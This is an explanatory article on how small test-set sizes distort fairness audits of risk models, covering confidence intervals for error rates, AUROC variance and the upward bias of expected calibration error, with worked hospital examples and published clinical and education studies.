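# Test-Set Size and Uncertainty in Fairness Audits of Small Groups

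## What a fairness audit measures and where sample size enters

A fairness audit compares how well a predictive model works for different groups of people, usually defined by a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Hospitals, courts and lenders use these models to estimate how likely a person is to fall ill, reoffend or miss a payment. A model can do well on average but badly for some groups, so the auditor computes the same performance figures for each group and looks for differences. The groups nearly always differ in size, and a figure from 200 people is less reliable than one from 10,000, even when the model works equally well for both groups.

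In this invented example, an auditor tests a hospital model that gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The auditor has data on 10,000 patients whose outcomes are known, 9,800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority group. In the majority group 980 patients returned, and in the minority group 20 did, so the base rate, the share of patients with the outcome, is 10% in both groups.

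These 10,000 patients are the test set, the labelled cases that the developers held back from training and use only to measure how well the model works. The model learned from a different set of cases, the training set, and developers usually adjust it on a third, the validation set, before the final test. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) split 4,652 records of young offenders in Catalonia, using 70% to train a model of reoffending, 10% to correct its predicted probabilities and 20% for testing. A model may make poor predictions for a group that is scarce in the training set. Scarcity in the test set makes it hard to tell whether this has happened, so Petersen and colleagues consider representation in the test set at least as important as representation in the training set.

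### From risk scores to error rates

A score often has to be turned into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the hospital offers extra follow-up care to every patient with a score of 0.15 or more. Each patient then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the model flagged them and whether they came back. A confusion matrix is a table of the number of patients in each category.

| | Minority group (200) | Majority group (9,800) |
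|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, came back) | 14 | 735 |
| False negatives (not flagged, came back) | 6 | 245 |
| False positives (flagged, did not come back) | 27 | 1,323 |
| True negatives (not flagged, did not come back) | 153 | 7,497 |
| Selection rate | 20.5% | 21% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% |

The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the model flags. The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share flagged among people who have the outcome. Its complement, the false negative rate, is the share of those people whom the model misses. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who do not have the outcome. These rates have different denominators, and in a small group some of those denominators can be very small.

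The model finds 70% of the minority patients who need help and 75% of those in the majority group. It seems to miss more of the minority patients, but only 20 of the 200 people in that group need help, and the two rates would have been identical if the model had found one more of them. In *KAISEN*, an audit procedure for clinical models tested on synthetic data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) explain that the sample size that matters for a gap in true positive rates is the number of positive cases in the smaller group.

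In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that in the Adult income dataset, a common benchmark in fairness research, some intersectional groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many groups defined by race and ten-year age band have exactly one. If none of a group's members has the outcome, its true positive rate is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) counted such undefined cases for 21 metrics and warned that they mislead when auditors handle them carelessly.

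Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that the standard practice is to compute one number on the test set and compare it with a fixed limit. He argues that this produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. The audit used a limit of 0.10 on gaps in the false negative rate, and no group exceeded it. The largest gap by ethnicity, about 0.03, was between Asian patients (1,966 cases) and patients of other or unknown ethnicity (4,119 cases). The gap between White patients (41,364 cases) and Black patients (11,299 cases) was 0.001. The highest and lowest rates were therefore both in the smaller groups. Either noise or a real difference could produce that pattern, and the rates alone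 are not enough to tell which did.

### Calibration and discriminative ability

Applying a threshold to a risk score discards information, and some decisions don't use a threshold, since a doctor may read the score and then decide. Petersen and colleagues therefore argue for judging the score itself. They consider a risk score fair if it has similar "epistemic value" for every group, meaning that it is about equally useful for learning the true risks of the people in each. They divide epistemic value into two properties.

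Discriminative ability is how well the score ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The term is unrelated to unfair discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. The minority group has 20 patients who came back and 180 who did not, which makes 3,600 pairs of one positive and one negative case. AUROC for this group is the share of those pairs that the score puts in the right order, again counting ties as half. A score with no discriminative ability has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

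A risk score is calibrated when its predictions match observed frequencies. Of the people with a score of 0.2, about 20% should have the outcome. Calibration within groups requires this in each group separately and at every level of the score, so that P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, where Y is the outcome, R the score and G the group. A score can be calibrated for the population as a whole while overestimating risk in one group and underestimating it in another.

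Calibration and AUROC measure independent properties of a model. A model that gives every patient in the example a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of them do come back, but it cannot distinguish between patients. A model that gives 0.51 to everyone who will come back and 0.49 to everyone who won't ranks patients perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. Its scores are still useless as estimates of risk, because all the patients scored 0.51 come back and none of those scored 0.49 do.

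In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluated ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUROC was 0.91, but the women had 23% more malignant tumours than its scores implied. They add that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, yet even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised not to have advanced surgery. An audit that compares only AUROC between groups would miss this kind of calibration error in one of them. *Calibration*, an overview for medical researchers, reports that reviews have found that researchers check calibration far less often than discriminative ability.

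### Scatter and statistical bias

A small test group affects a measurement in two ways, and a coin is enough to show both.

If someone tosses a fair coin ten times and writes down the share of heads, it may be 30% or 60%, but over many rounds the shares average 50%, the true value. Variance measures how widely the shares scatter around that average, and the standard error expresses this scatter as a typical distance from it.

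Suppose the same person now records how far each round's share of heads was from 50%, ignoring the direction. The true distance for a fair coin is zero, but rounds with 40% and 60% heads both give ten points, and no round can give a negative distance to offset them. Over many rounds of ten tosses, the recorded distance averages about 12 points. This difference between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value is called statistical bias. Adding more rounds does not reduce it, but making each round longer does. With 1,000 tosses per round, the average distance drops to a little over one point.

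The true positive rate behaves like the share of heads. If the model finds 75% of the minority patients who come back, one test set may show 12 out of 20 and another 17, but the average over many test sets is 75%. Calibration error behaves like the distance, because it averages the gaps between predicted and observed risk without regard to their sign. Suppose the true risk is exactly 10% in both groups, so the model that gives everyone a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated for both. Chance alone will still leave an average gap of about 1.7 percentage points in test groups of 200, and about 0.24 points in test groups of 9,800. On average, the minority group's calibration error will therefore look about seven times as large.

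Variance can make a small group's results look better or worse than they should, and readers can see this uncertainty in a correctly calculated error bar. But the statistical bias in calibration error tends to make the model look worse for the minority, and an error bar drawn around the biased number is therefore in the wrong place too.

Lum and colleagues point out that "biased" has two meanings in a fairness audit. People call a model biased when its performance differs between groups, which may be an injustice. An estimator is statistically biased when its expected value differs from the true value, and this error can make a fair model look unfair.

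### Three requirements for comparing groups

From considerations like these Petersen and colleagues derive three requirements for the metrics in a fairness comparison.

The first requirement is that a calibration metric should not depend on discriminative ability, nor a discrimination metric on calibration. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), fails this requirement because it mixes the two properties. If it is worse for the minority group, the auditor does not know whether that group's scores are too high, too low or uninformative. The remedies differ, because recalibration can shift scores that are too high but cannot supply information that the model lacks. Error rates at a threshold also mix the two properties. For example, dividing all scores by 100 leaves the ranking intact but reduces the true positive rate to zero.

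Most published fairness metrics that compare model performance do not measure calibration and discriminative ability separately. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) collected 62 fairness metrics, 47 of which compare model performance. Of those 47, 26 depend on a threshold, five measure overall performance, as the Brier score does, and 16 measure calibration or discriminative ability alone. The other 31 mix the two, but may still be right for a particular decision. For example, a hospital with a fixed threshold has good reason to care how many patients it misses.

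The second requirement is sample-size-unbiasedness, meaning that the expected value of the metric should not depend on the number of test cases. AUROC meets this requirement, but the standard calibration error does not. The requirement concerns only the average, so an AUROC from 20 positive cases can still be far off in the auditor's one test set. Petersen and colleagues therefore treat measuring the uncertainty as a separate duty.

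The last requirement is that the metric should depend little on a group's base rate. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the outcome, depends heavily on it. At the majority group's true-positive and false-positive rates (75% and 15%), about 36% of flagged patients come back when the base rate is 10%, and 68% when it is 30%, although the model sorts patients equally well in both cases. The Brier score, where lower is better, also varies with the base rate. A model that predicts the base rate for everyone scores 0.25 when that rate is 50% and 0.09 when it is 10%.

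Error rates can also mislead, because they can differ between groups even when every score is correct. Petersen and colleagues construct two groups with base rates of two-thirds and one-third, and a model that gives every person's true risk exactly. Calibration is perfect and AUROC is the same in both groups, but the scores of people with the same outcome are distributed differently in the two groups. A shared threshold can therefore give the groups different error rates.

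AUROC fares best here, though its use for rare outcomes is disputed. Petersen and colleagues argue that it can mislead when few people have the outcome, and instead use a measure based on precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (the true positive rate), normalised for the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC is not misleading, because it measures ranking, and the difficulty of getting a good positive predictive value for a rare event is a separate issue. Both sides agree that the unnormalised area under the precision-recall curve changes with the base rate, which makes it a poor choice for comparing groups.

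We also can't expect more than "little" dependence, because AUROC varies with case mix, the spread of characteristics in the sample, as *Model-Based ROC Curve* explains. If age drives the risk, patients who are all between 70 and 75 are harder to rank than patients aged 20 to 90. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the problem isn't limited to AUROC. When the data of two groups follow different distributions, even the best possible model will generally perform differently on them, and a larger test set only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

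## Why error rates and AUROC are imprecise in small groups

Estimates of the true positive rate and AUROC are correct on average over many test sets, but in a small group the estimate from any one test set can be far from the true value.

### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose the hospital model finds each returning patient with probability p. Write down 1 for each patient it finds and 0 for each it misses. These records average p. A record lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so its variance (the average squared distance) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent records add, so the total for n patients has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

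SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of cases in the metric's denominator, which can be much smaller than the group. The auditor does not know p and puts the observed rate in its place. For the hospital example this gives:

| | Minority group | Standard error | Majority group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 41 of 200 | 2.9 points | 2,058 of 9,800 | 0.4 points |
| False positive rate | 27 of 180 | 2.7 points | 1,323 of 8,820 | 0.4 points |
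| Positive predictive value | 14 of 41 | 7.4 points | 735 of 2,058 | 1.1 points |
| True positive rate | 14 of 20 | 10.2 points | 735 of 980 | 1.4 points |

The standard error of the minority group's true positive rate is almost four times that of its false positive rate, although both come from the same 200 people. Halving the true positive rate's standard error would take four times as many returning patients. At a base rate of 10%, that means testing 800 minority patients to get 80 who return.

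The variance of the gap between two groups is the sum of the variances of their estimates. The gap in true positive rates is 5 points, and its standard error is √(10.2² + 1.4²), or about 10.3 points. The minority group accounts for 98% of the gap's variance, so even an unlimited number of majority patients would only reduce the standard error to 10.2 points.

### Confidence intervals for a rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a model finds 1,600 of 2,000 positive cases, the rate is 80% and the interval runs from 78.2% to 81.8%. If it finds 16 of 20, the rate is still 80%, but the interval runs from 62.5% to 97.5%.

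The textbook interval relies on the bell curve, which describes small counts badly. For 19 of 20, its upper end is about 105%. For 20 of 20, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals miss the true value. They studied language-model benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to questions a model gets right or wrong and patients it finds or misses. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

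The Wilson interval mends this by changing which standard error it uses. For every candidate value of the true rate, it calculates the standard error that this candidate would imply, and it keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two end points, with p̂ as the observed rate and z = 1.96, gives:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

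For 16 of 20, the interval is 58% to 92%. It extends further below 80% than above it because observed rates vary more when the true rate is near 60% than when it is near 95%. For 20 of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It excludes a candidate rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. For 16 of 20, it gives an interval of 56% to 94%. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but because counts are whole numbers, coverage is usually above 95% and the intervals are wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, and both did well at every size they tested.

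Newcombe's hybrid score method extends the Wilson interval to the gap between two groups' rates. It measures the distance from each rate to the relevant end of its Wilson interval, then takes the square root of the sum of the two squared distances. In the hospital example, the Wilson interval is 48% to 85% for the minority group and 72% to 78% for the majority group, so the interval for the gap runs from 27 points worse for the minority group to 11 points better.

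All these formulas treat the cases as independent. If one patient accounts for five of the 20 returns, the model may well find all five or miss all five, so the 20 returns contain less information than returns from 20 different patients would. Statisticians can increase the standard error to allow for such clusters, but in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the resulting wider textbook intervals were also unreliable on small datasets.

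### AUROC depends mostly on the rarer outcome

AUROC for the minority group is an average over 3,600 pairs, each made up of one patient who returned and one who did not. A randomly drawn pair is in the right order with probability θ, the true AUROC. The average therefore has expected value θ regardless of how many pairs there are or whether they are independent, so AUROC is unbiased at any sample size, provided that each outcome occurs at least once.

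Its variance is another matter. If the 3,600 pairs were independent, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of only 0.007. But each returning patient belongs to 180 pairs, so one patient with a misleadingly low score spoils many comparisons at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give a formula that allows for the overlap:

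SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen positive cases both score higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and Q₂ is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than two randomly chosen negative ones. An auditor can estimate both from the data or use the approximations Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions.

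With θ = 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. For 20 positive and 180 negative cases, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.19, 0.71 and 14.38. Dividing their sum by 3,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.065, nine times what it would be if the pairs were independent. The 95% interval is about 0.62 to 0.88, wide enough to include both a weak model and a very good one. With a hundred times as many cases of each kind, the standard error is 0.0065 and the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.76.

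The last of the three terms makes up 94% of the total, and it shrinks only when the number of positive cases grows. If the auditor kept the same 20 returning patients and added an unlimited number of patients who did not return, the standard error would fall only from 0.065 to 0.063. Although AUROC uses every patient in the group, its precision here depends mostly on the 20 who returned.

Measures based on precision and recall suffer from the same scarcity of positive cases, and they also change with the base rate. With a base rate of π,

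precision = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For a useless score the two rates are equal and precision is π at every threshold, so the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.10 in one group and 0.30 in another if those are their base rates.

Average precision, the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, is also biased in small samples. A random score averages about 0.122 in a group with 20 positives among 200 cases, but 0.100 in a group with 2,000 positives among 20,000 cases. In this example, the bias makes the score look better in the smaller group.

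### What noise looks like in education models

Some published comparisons involve groups much smaller than 200. *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2025) cites an education study that found a model "somewhat" better for Hispanic students (AUROC 0.81) than for White students (0.80) in a dataset with 18 Hispanic students. Another study it cites had 831 White students and four Native American students.

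They simulated such comparisons with a model that was fair by construction. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 students, with between 10 and 4,000 of them in a target group. They gave each student a true label and flipped it with a fixed probability to produce the model's prediction. Because this probability was the same for everyone, any gap between the groups was noise. They ran each combination of settings 100 times and recorded the range that held the middle 90% of the gaps.

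With a target group of 10 out of 1,000, 30% positive cases and a 10% error rate, the gap in false positive rates ranged from −0.115 to 0.188. Such a group has about seven negative cases. The gap is about −0.10 if the model wrongly flags none of them and about +0.19 if it flags two, so which group the model seems to favour depends on one or two students. With a target group of 500 out of 10,000, the range narrowed to −0.019 to 0.028.

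The false negative rate was much less precise when positive cases were rare. With 5% positive cases and a group of 10, its gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.902. A group that small often has a single positive case, and if the model misses that student, the false negative rate is 100%.

Choi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that neither the error rate nor the share of positive cases mattered much for this variability, but the comparisons they printed could hardly have revealed an effect of either. They compared error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, which have the same variance term, p(1 − p) = 0.09. They also varied the share of positive cases from 5% to 40%, but in a group of 10 this only reduces the number of negative cases, the denominator of the false positive rate, from nine or ten to six.

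*Beyond "Biased or Not"* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026), a longer version, adds AUROC and reverses the conclusion. With a true AUROC of 0.6 and a target group of 10, the AUROC gap ranged from −0.561 to 0.404 when 10% of both groups were positive, and from −0.232 to 0.286 when 40% were. The range is wider in the first case, as Hanley and McNeil's formula predicts, because the target group has one positive student rather than four.

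At a true AUROC of 0.9 with one positive student, the range of the AUROC gap was lopsided, from −0.339 to 0.121. According to the 2026 paper, a negative gap is therefore likely to arise by chance. In this design, though, the single positive student outranks all nine others about 60% of the time, which gives the small group a perfect AUROC and a positive gap. The average gap is still zero because most samples make the small group look slightly better off, while a minority make it look far worse off.

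Both papers also analyse real records of 3,630 students, which a model used to predict who would graduate. The false positive rate was 6.3 points higher for women than for men, with a Newcombe interval from −2.8 to 15.3 points. This rate depends only on the students who dropped out, and the test set contained only about 210 such women and 210 such men, although neither group was small overall.

The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the AUROC gap of 0.032 by resampling the data (a bootstrap), and obtained an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. This interval is probably too narrow, because each resample had 3,630 students and the test set had about 1,090. Hanley and McNeil's formula, applied to the test set, gives an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.10.

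### Two clinical studies

In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to make a diabetes model fairer to older patients by training a neural network to discard information about age. They compared it with an ordinary logistic regression. Their main test set had 154 women, 13 of them over 50, and nine of those 13 had diabetes. The logistic regression found five of the nine, and the neural network found seven. That difference of two patients raised the true positive rate for women over 50 from 56% to 78%.

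The researchers repeated the procedure on five other random splits of the data, whose test sets had between 9 and 13 diabetic patients over 50. The true positive rate for this group ranged from 56% to 100% for the ordinary model and from 50% to 100% for the debiased model. The standard deviations were 19 and 20 percentage points. The debiased model's average was one point lower than the ordinary model's, whereas on the original split its rate had been 22 points higher.

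These standard deviations reflect both test-set noise and differences in training, because the researchers retrained both models on every split. At a true positive rate of 74%, the formula for a proportion gives an expected standard error from test-set noise alone of 0.12 with 13 patients and 0.15 with nine. A standard deviation from five values is itself rough, so the small number of test patients could account for most of the spread.

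Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease*, predicted which patients would fail to respond to the drug infliximab. They broke down the results for 97 patients by age, sex and disease severity. The subgroup aged 40 and over had four patients, none of whom responded. The model flagged all four, so its accuracy, precision and true positive rate were all 100%, each with a Wilson interval of 51% to 100%. Its AUROC was undefined because the subgroup had no responders.

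Two of the 22 patients under 16 were non-responders. The model scored both higher than all 20 responders but below the threshold, so its AUROC was 1.000 and its true positive rate was zero. Both figures are very imprecise because there were only two positive cases. Hanley and McNeil's formula doesn't capture this imprecision, because it gives a standard error of zero when the observed AUROC is 1. The textbook interval for 20 out of 20 fails in the same way. Jiang and colleagues draw no conclusion about fairness from these subgroups.

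### Jumps, undefined values and another meaning of "bias"

With four positive cases, a true positive rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Briscoe and colleagues study how this coarseness affects metrics, and call the resulting irregularity "jaggedness". Suppose a model's underlying true positive rate is 75%, and a regulator requires a measured rate of at least 75% in each group's test set. With 19 positive cases, the model must find at least 15, which it does 47% of the time. With 20, it must still find at least 15, but the extra case raises the same model's chance of passing to 62%.

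Briscoe and colleagues call such effects "sample-size-induced bias", but note that this is not bias in the classical statistical sense. The observed rate averages 75% with either 19 or 20 cases, and because it is a simple proportion, its average is the same at any sample size above zero. Sample size instead affects which scores are possible and how probability is spread over them.

Some of the 21 metrics in the paper are also statistically biased. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2x/(1 + x), where x is the number of true positives divided by the total number of true positives, false positives and false negatives. This function is concave, so a chance drop in x lowers F1 more than an equal rise increases it, and F1 is too low on average in small groups.

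The paper counts undefined values across every possible confusion matrix. A group of n people has (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 possible matrices, or 286 for a group of 10. The true positive rate is undefined in 11 of them. F1 is undefined in 66 if the auditor calculates it from the reciprocals of precision and recall, but in only one with the simplified formula. These counts weight every matrix equally, which understates the practical problem. At a base rate of 10%, a group of 10 has no positive cases 35% of the time, and a group of 20 has none 12% of the time.

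Briscoe and colleagues propose two remedies. Their MATCH test calculates the probability of a score at least as low as the observed one if the small group had the same underlying rates as a reference group. In the hospital example, a model that finds 75% of returning patients would find 14 or fewer out of 20 about 38% of the time, so the minority group's result is unremarkable. For a simple proportion, MATCH is the ordinary binomial test. It treats the reference rate as exactly known, which is reasonable with 980 returning patients in the reference group but not when both groups are small.

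The other remedy, Cross-Prior Smoothing, adds λ imaginary people to the small group's confusion matrix, distributed over the four cells in the same proportions as the reference group. Briscoe and colleagues suggest a λ of 5, 10 or 20. For example, suppose a small group has 20 patients, two of whom return, and the model finds one of those two. With λ = 20, two of the 20 imaginary people return, and the model finds 1.5 of them. The true positive rate rises from 50% to 62.5%, halfway to the reference group's 75%.

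Briscoe and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing small samples from larger groups in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk assessments, and in US income data, then comparing the estimates with each full group's score. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error, which combines variance and statistical bias, for all 15 metrics they tried.

Their own formula implies that smoothing understates the gap an audit is meant to find, although they say it does not compromise the assessment of bias. If a cell's true share is p in the small group and p′ in the reference group, smoothing shifts the estimate by λ/(n + λ) × (p′ − p) on average. In a group of 20 with λ = 20, that removes half of any real difference between the groups. The smoothed figure may well still be the better estimate of how the model performs for the small group.

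## Why calibration error looks worse in small groups

The standard calibration error averages absolute distances, so it tends to be too high in small samples, like the distances in the coin example.

### How to compute the expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration in machine learning. An auditor computes it separately for each group:

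1. Sort the group's test cases by score and divide them into B bins. The bins can have equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or equal mass, meaning the same number of cases in each.
2. In each bin, calculate the average score and the observed frequency, which is the share of cases with the outcome.
3. Take the gap between the two and drop its sign.
4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

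With n_b cases in bin b, observed frequency ȳ_b and average score s̄_b, this is

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |ȳ_b − s̄_b|

The most popular version uses 15 equal-width bins, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022). To keep the arithmetic short, the table below sorts the 200 minority patients from the hospital example into five bins of 40.

| Average score | Returns expected | Returns observed | Observed frequency | Gap |
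|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| 3% | 1.2 | 0 | 0% | −3 points |
| 4.5% | 1.8 | 2 | 5% | +0.5 points |
| 7.5% | 3.0 | 2 | 5% | −2.5 points |
| 33% | 13.2 | 14 | 35% | +2 points |

The scores add up to 20 expected returns and 20 patients returned, so the signed gaps average zero. Their absolute values average 2.2 points, which is the ECE. In a group of 200, a perfectly calibrated model with these scores would have an average ECE of about 3.2 points, so an ECE of 2.2 is not evidence of miscalibration. In the majority group, with 1,960 patients per bin, the same perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.45 points.

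### Where the upward bias comes from

In a perfectly calibrated bin, the gap is entirely sampling error. It averages zero over many test sets, with a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n_b), where r is the risk in the bin. If the error follows a bell curve, its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. Every bin therefore contributes a positive amount on average, and these amounts don't cancel when averaged over the bins.

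For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rest is short. Equal-mass bins contain n/B cases each, and √(r(1 − r)) averages π/8, or about 0.39. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.39 gives

expected ECE ≈ 0.31 × √(B/n)

This is an approximation. It relies on the bell curve and treats all scores within a bin as equal, so it is rough when a bin has only a handful of cases. For a perfectly calibrated model, whose true error is zero, it gives these values:

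| Test cases | ECE with 5 bins | ECE with 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 |

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, proved an exact result for the version of the measure that squares the gaps. With evenly spread scores and B bins of equal width, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected squared error of B/(6n), times a factor that is close to 1 unless there are nearly as many bins as cases. With 15 bins and 100 cases, the expected squared error is 0.025, or a root-mean-square error of 16 points. This is higher than the 12 points in the table because squaring gives large gaps more weight, but both figures grow with √(B/n).

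The constant 0.31 applies when scores are evenly spread. Sampling error is largest for risks near 50%, so the constant is about 0.40 for a group whose scores all lie near 0.5 and about 0.17 for one whose scores lie near 0.05. Two perfectly calibrated groups of the same size can therefore have quite different ECEs if one is at higher risk. This means ECE also doesn't meet the requirement that a metric should depend little on the base rate.

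### Why the bias is largest for well-calibrated models

The sign only matters if chance can carry the estimated gap across zero. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the result "folding bias", because dropping the sign folds the negative part of the distribution onto the positive part. If the true gap is e and its estimate has standard error σ, the average absolute estimate is

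σ√(2/π) exp(−e²/2σ²) + e[2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In their illustration, where the standard error is about 0.03, a true gap of 0.010 produces an average absolute estimate of 0.025. A true gap of 0.045 produces 0.047, because few estimates fall on the wrong side of zero.

In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner (2022) derived the same pattern for ECE as a whole. The expected ECE falls as the test set grows, and falls faster for better calibrated models. This matters because developers often recalibrate a model before anyone audits it. Successful recalibration removes most of the real error, so the remaining ECE is largely sampling noise, which varies with group size.

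### How binning hides error

Binning can also make calibration error look smaller than it is. Suppose half the patients in a bin have a score of 12% and a true risk of 18%, and the other half have a score of 18% and a true risk of 12%. The average score and the average risk are both 15%, so the bin shows no gap, although every score is wrong by 6 percentage points.

Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that with unlimited data the binned error is never larger than the true error. They also proved that for any choice of bins, a model with continuous scores can have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an image classifier appeared to have an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to error that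 the wider bins had hidden. In a group of a few hundred people, an auditor couldn't draw that conclusion from a rise in ordinary ECE, because extra bins also add upward bias.

ECE can therefore be too high or too low. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with sample size. An auditor who uses 15 bins for every group may get mostly noise in the small group and miss real error in the large one. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error, at any sample size, without some assumption about how smoothly the true risk changes with the score.

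### A calibration gap in skin-cancer detection

Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, showed how this bias affects a fairness audit. They used PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of 2,298 photographs of skin lesions from 1,373 patients. Malignant lesions appear in 47% of the images. Skin tone is recorded for 1,494 images, and light-skinned cases outnumber dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1.

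They trained a neural network to separate malignant from benign lesions and repeated this on 25 splits of the data, keeping each patient's images together. The network ranked lesions about equally well in both groups, with no significant difference in AUROC or the other measures of classification performance. However, many calibration measures were better for light-skinned patients. These included ECE, its equal-mass version and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any single bin.

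Ricci Lara and colleagues then drew random subsamples of the light-skinned test cases, equal in number to the dark-skinned ones, and the calibration gap disappeared. They also compared the full light-skinned test set with a subsample of itself, and most calibration measures were significantly worse in the subsample. This comparison is the study's most direct evidence that sample size affects measured calibration, because the model and the population were the same.

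They call the original gap spurious, but the matched comparison doesn't establish that. At a ratio of 20 to 1, about 70 of the 1,494 images show dark skin, so each test set would have had roughly 14 of them. Matching made both groups that small, so a real difference in calibration could easily go undetected. The study shows that sample size alone can produce such a gap, but not whether the network was equally well calibrated for both groups.

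A significant difference can vanish after subsampling because the metric was biased or because the smaller sample inevitably has less power. To separate the two effects, Ricci Lara and colleagues built an artificial dataset of a million cases with known true probabilities. They left the scores perfectly calibrated in one version, distorted them slightly in a second, and distorted them severely in a third. For each version, they made 100 random splits and computed the metrics on between 10% and 100% of the test set.

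With perfectly calibrated scores, all three binned measures rose as the test set shrank. The rise was smaller with slightly distorted scores and smallest with severely distorted ones, where real error made up most of the measured error. Two other measures, based on the Brier score and on cross-entropy (a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome), changed little with sample size. The experiment confirms that the binned measures are biased, but it can't show how much of the gap found with real photographs came from that bias.

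An auditor matching group sizes can use more of the majority group's data by drawing many subsamples from it instead of one. The average ECE across subsamples estimates the majority group's expected ECE at the minority group's sample size, and the spread shows how much ECE varies between samples of that size. The minority group still has only one noisy ECE value. Matching sizes also leaves the comparison biased if the groups have different score distributions, because ECE's upward bias depends on the scores as well as on n.

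### Subtracting each bin's sampling variance

Squaring the gaps makes the bias easy to remove. If a bin's true gap is e and its observed frequency has variance v, the expected squared gap is e² + v. The excess is the variance itself, and the auditor can estimate it from the same bin and subtract it. For a model that gives every case in a bin the same score, this gives the debiased squared calibration error that Kumar and colleagues took over from meteorology:

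Σ (n_b/n) [(ȳ_b − s̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)]

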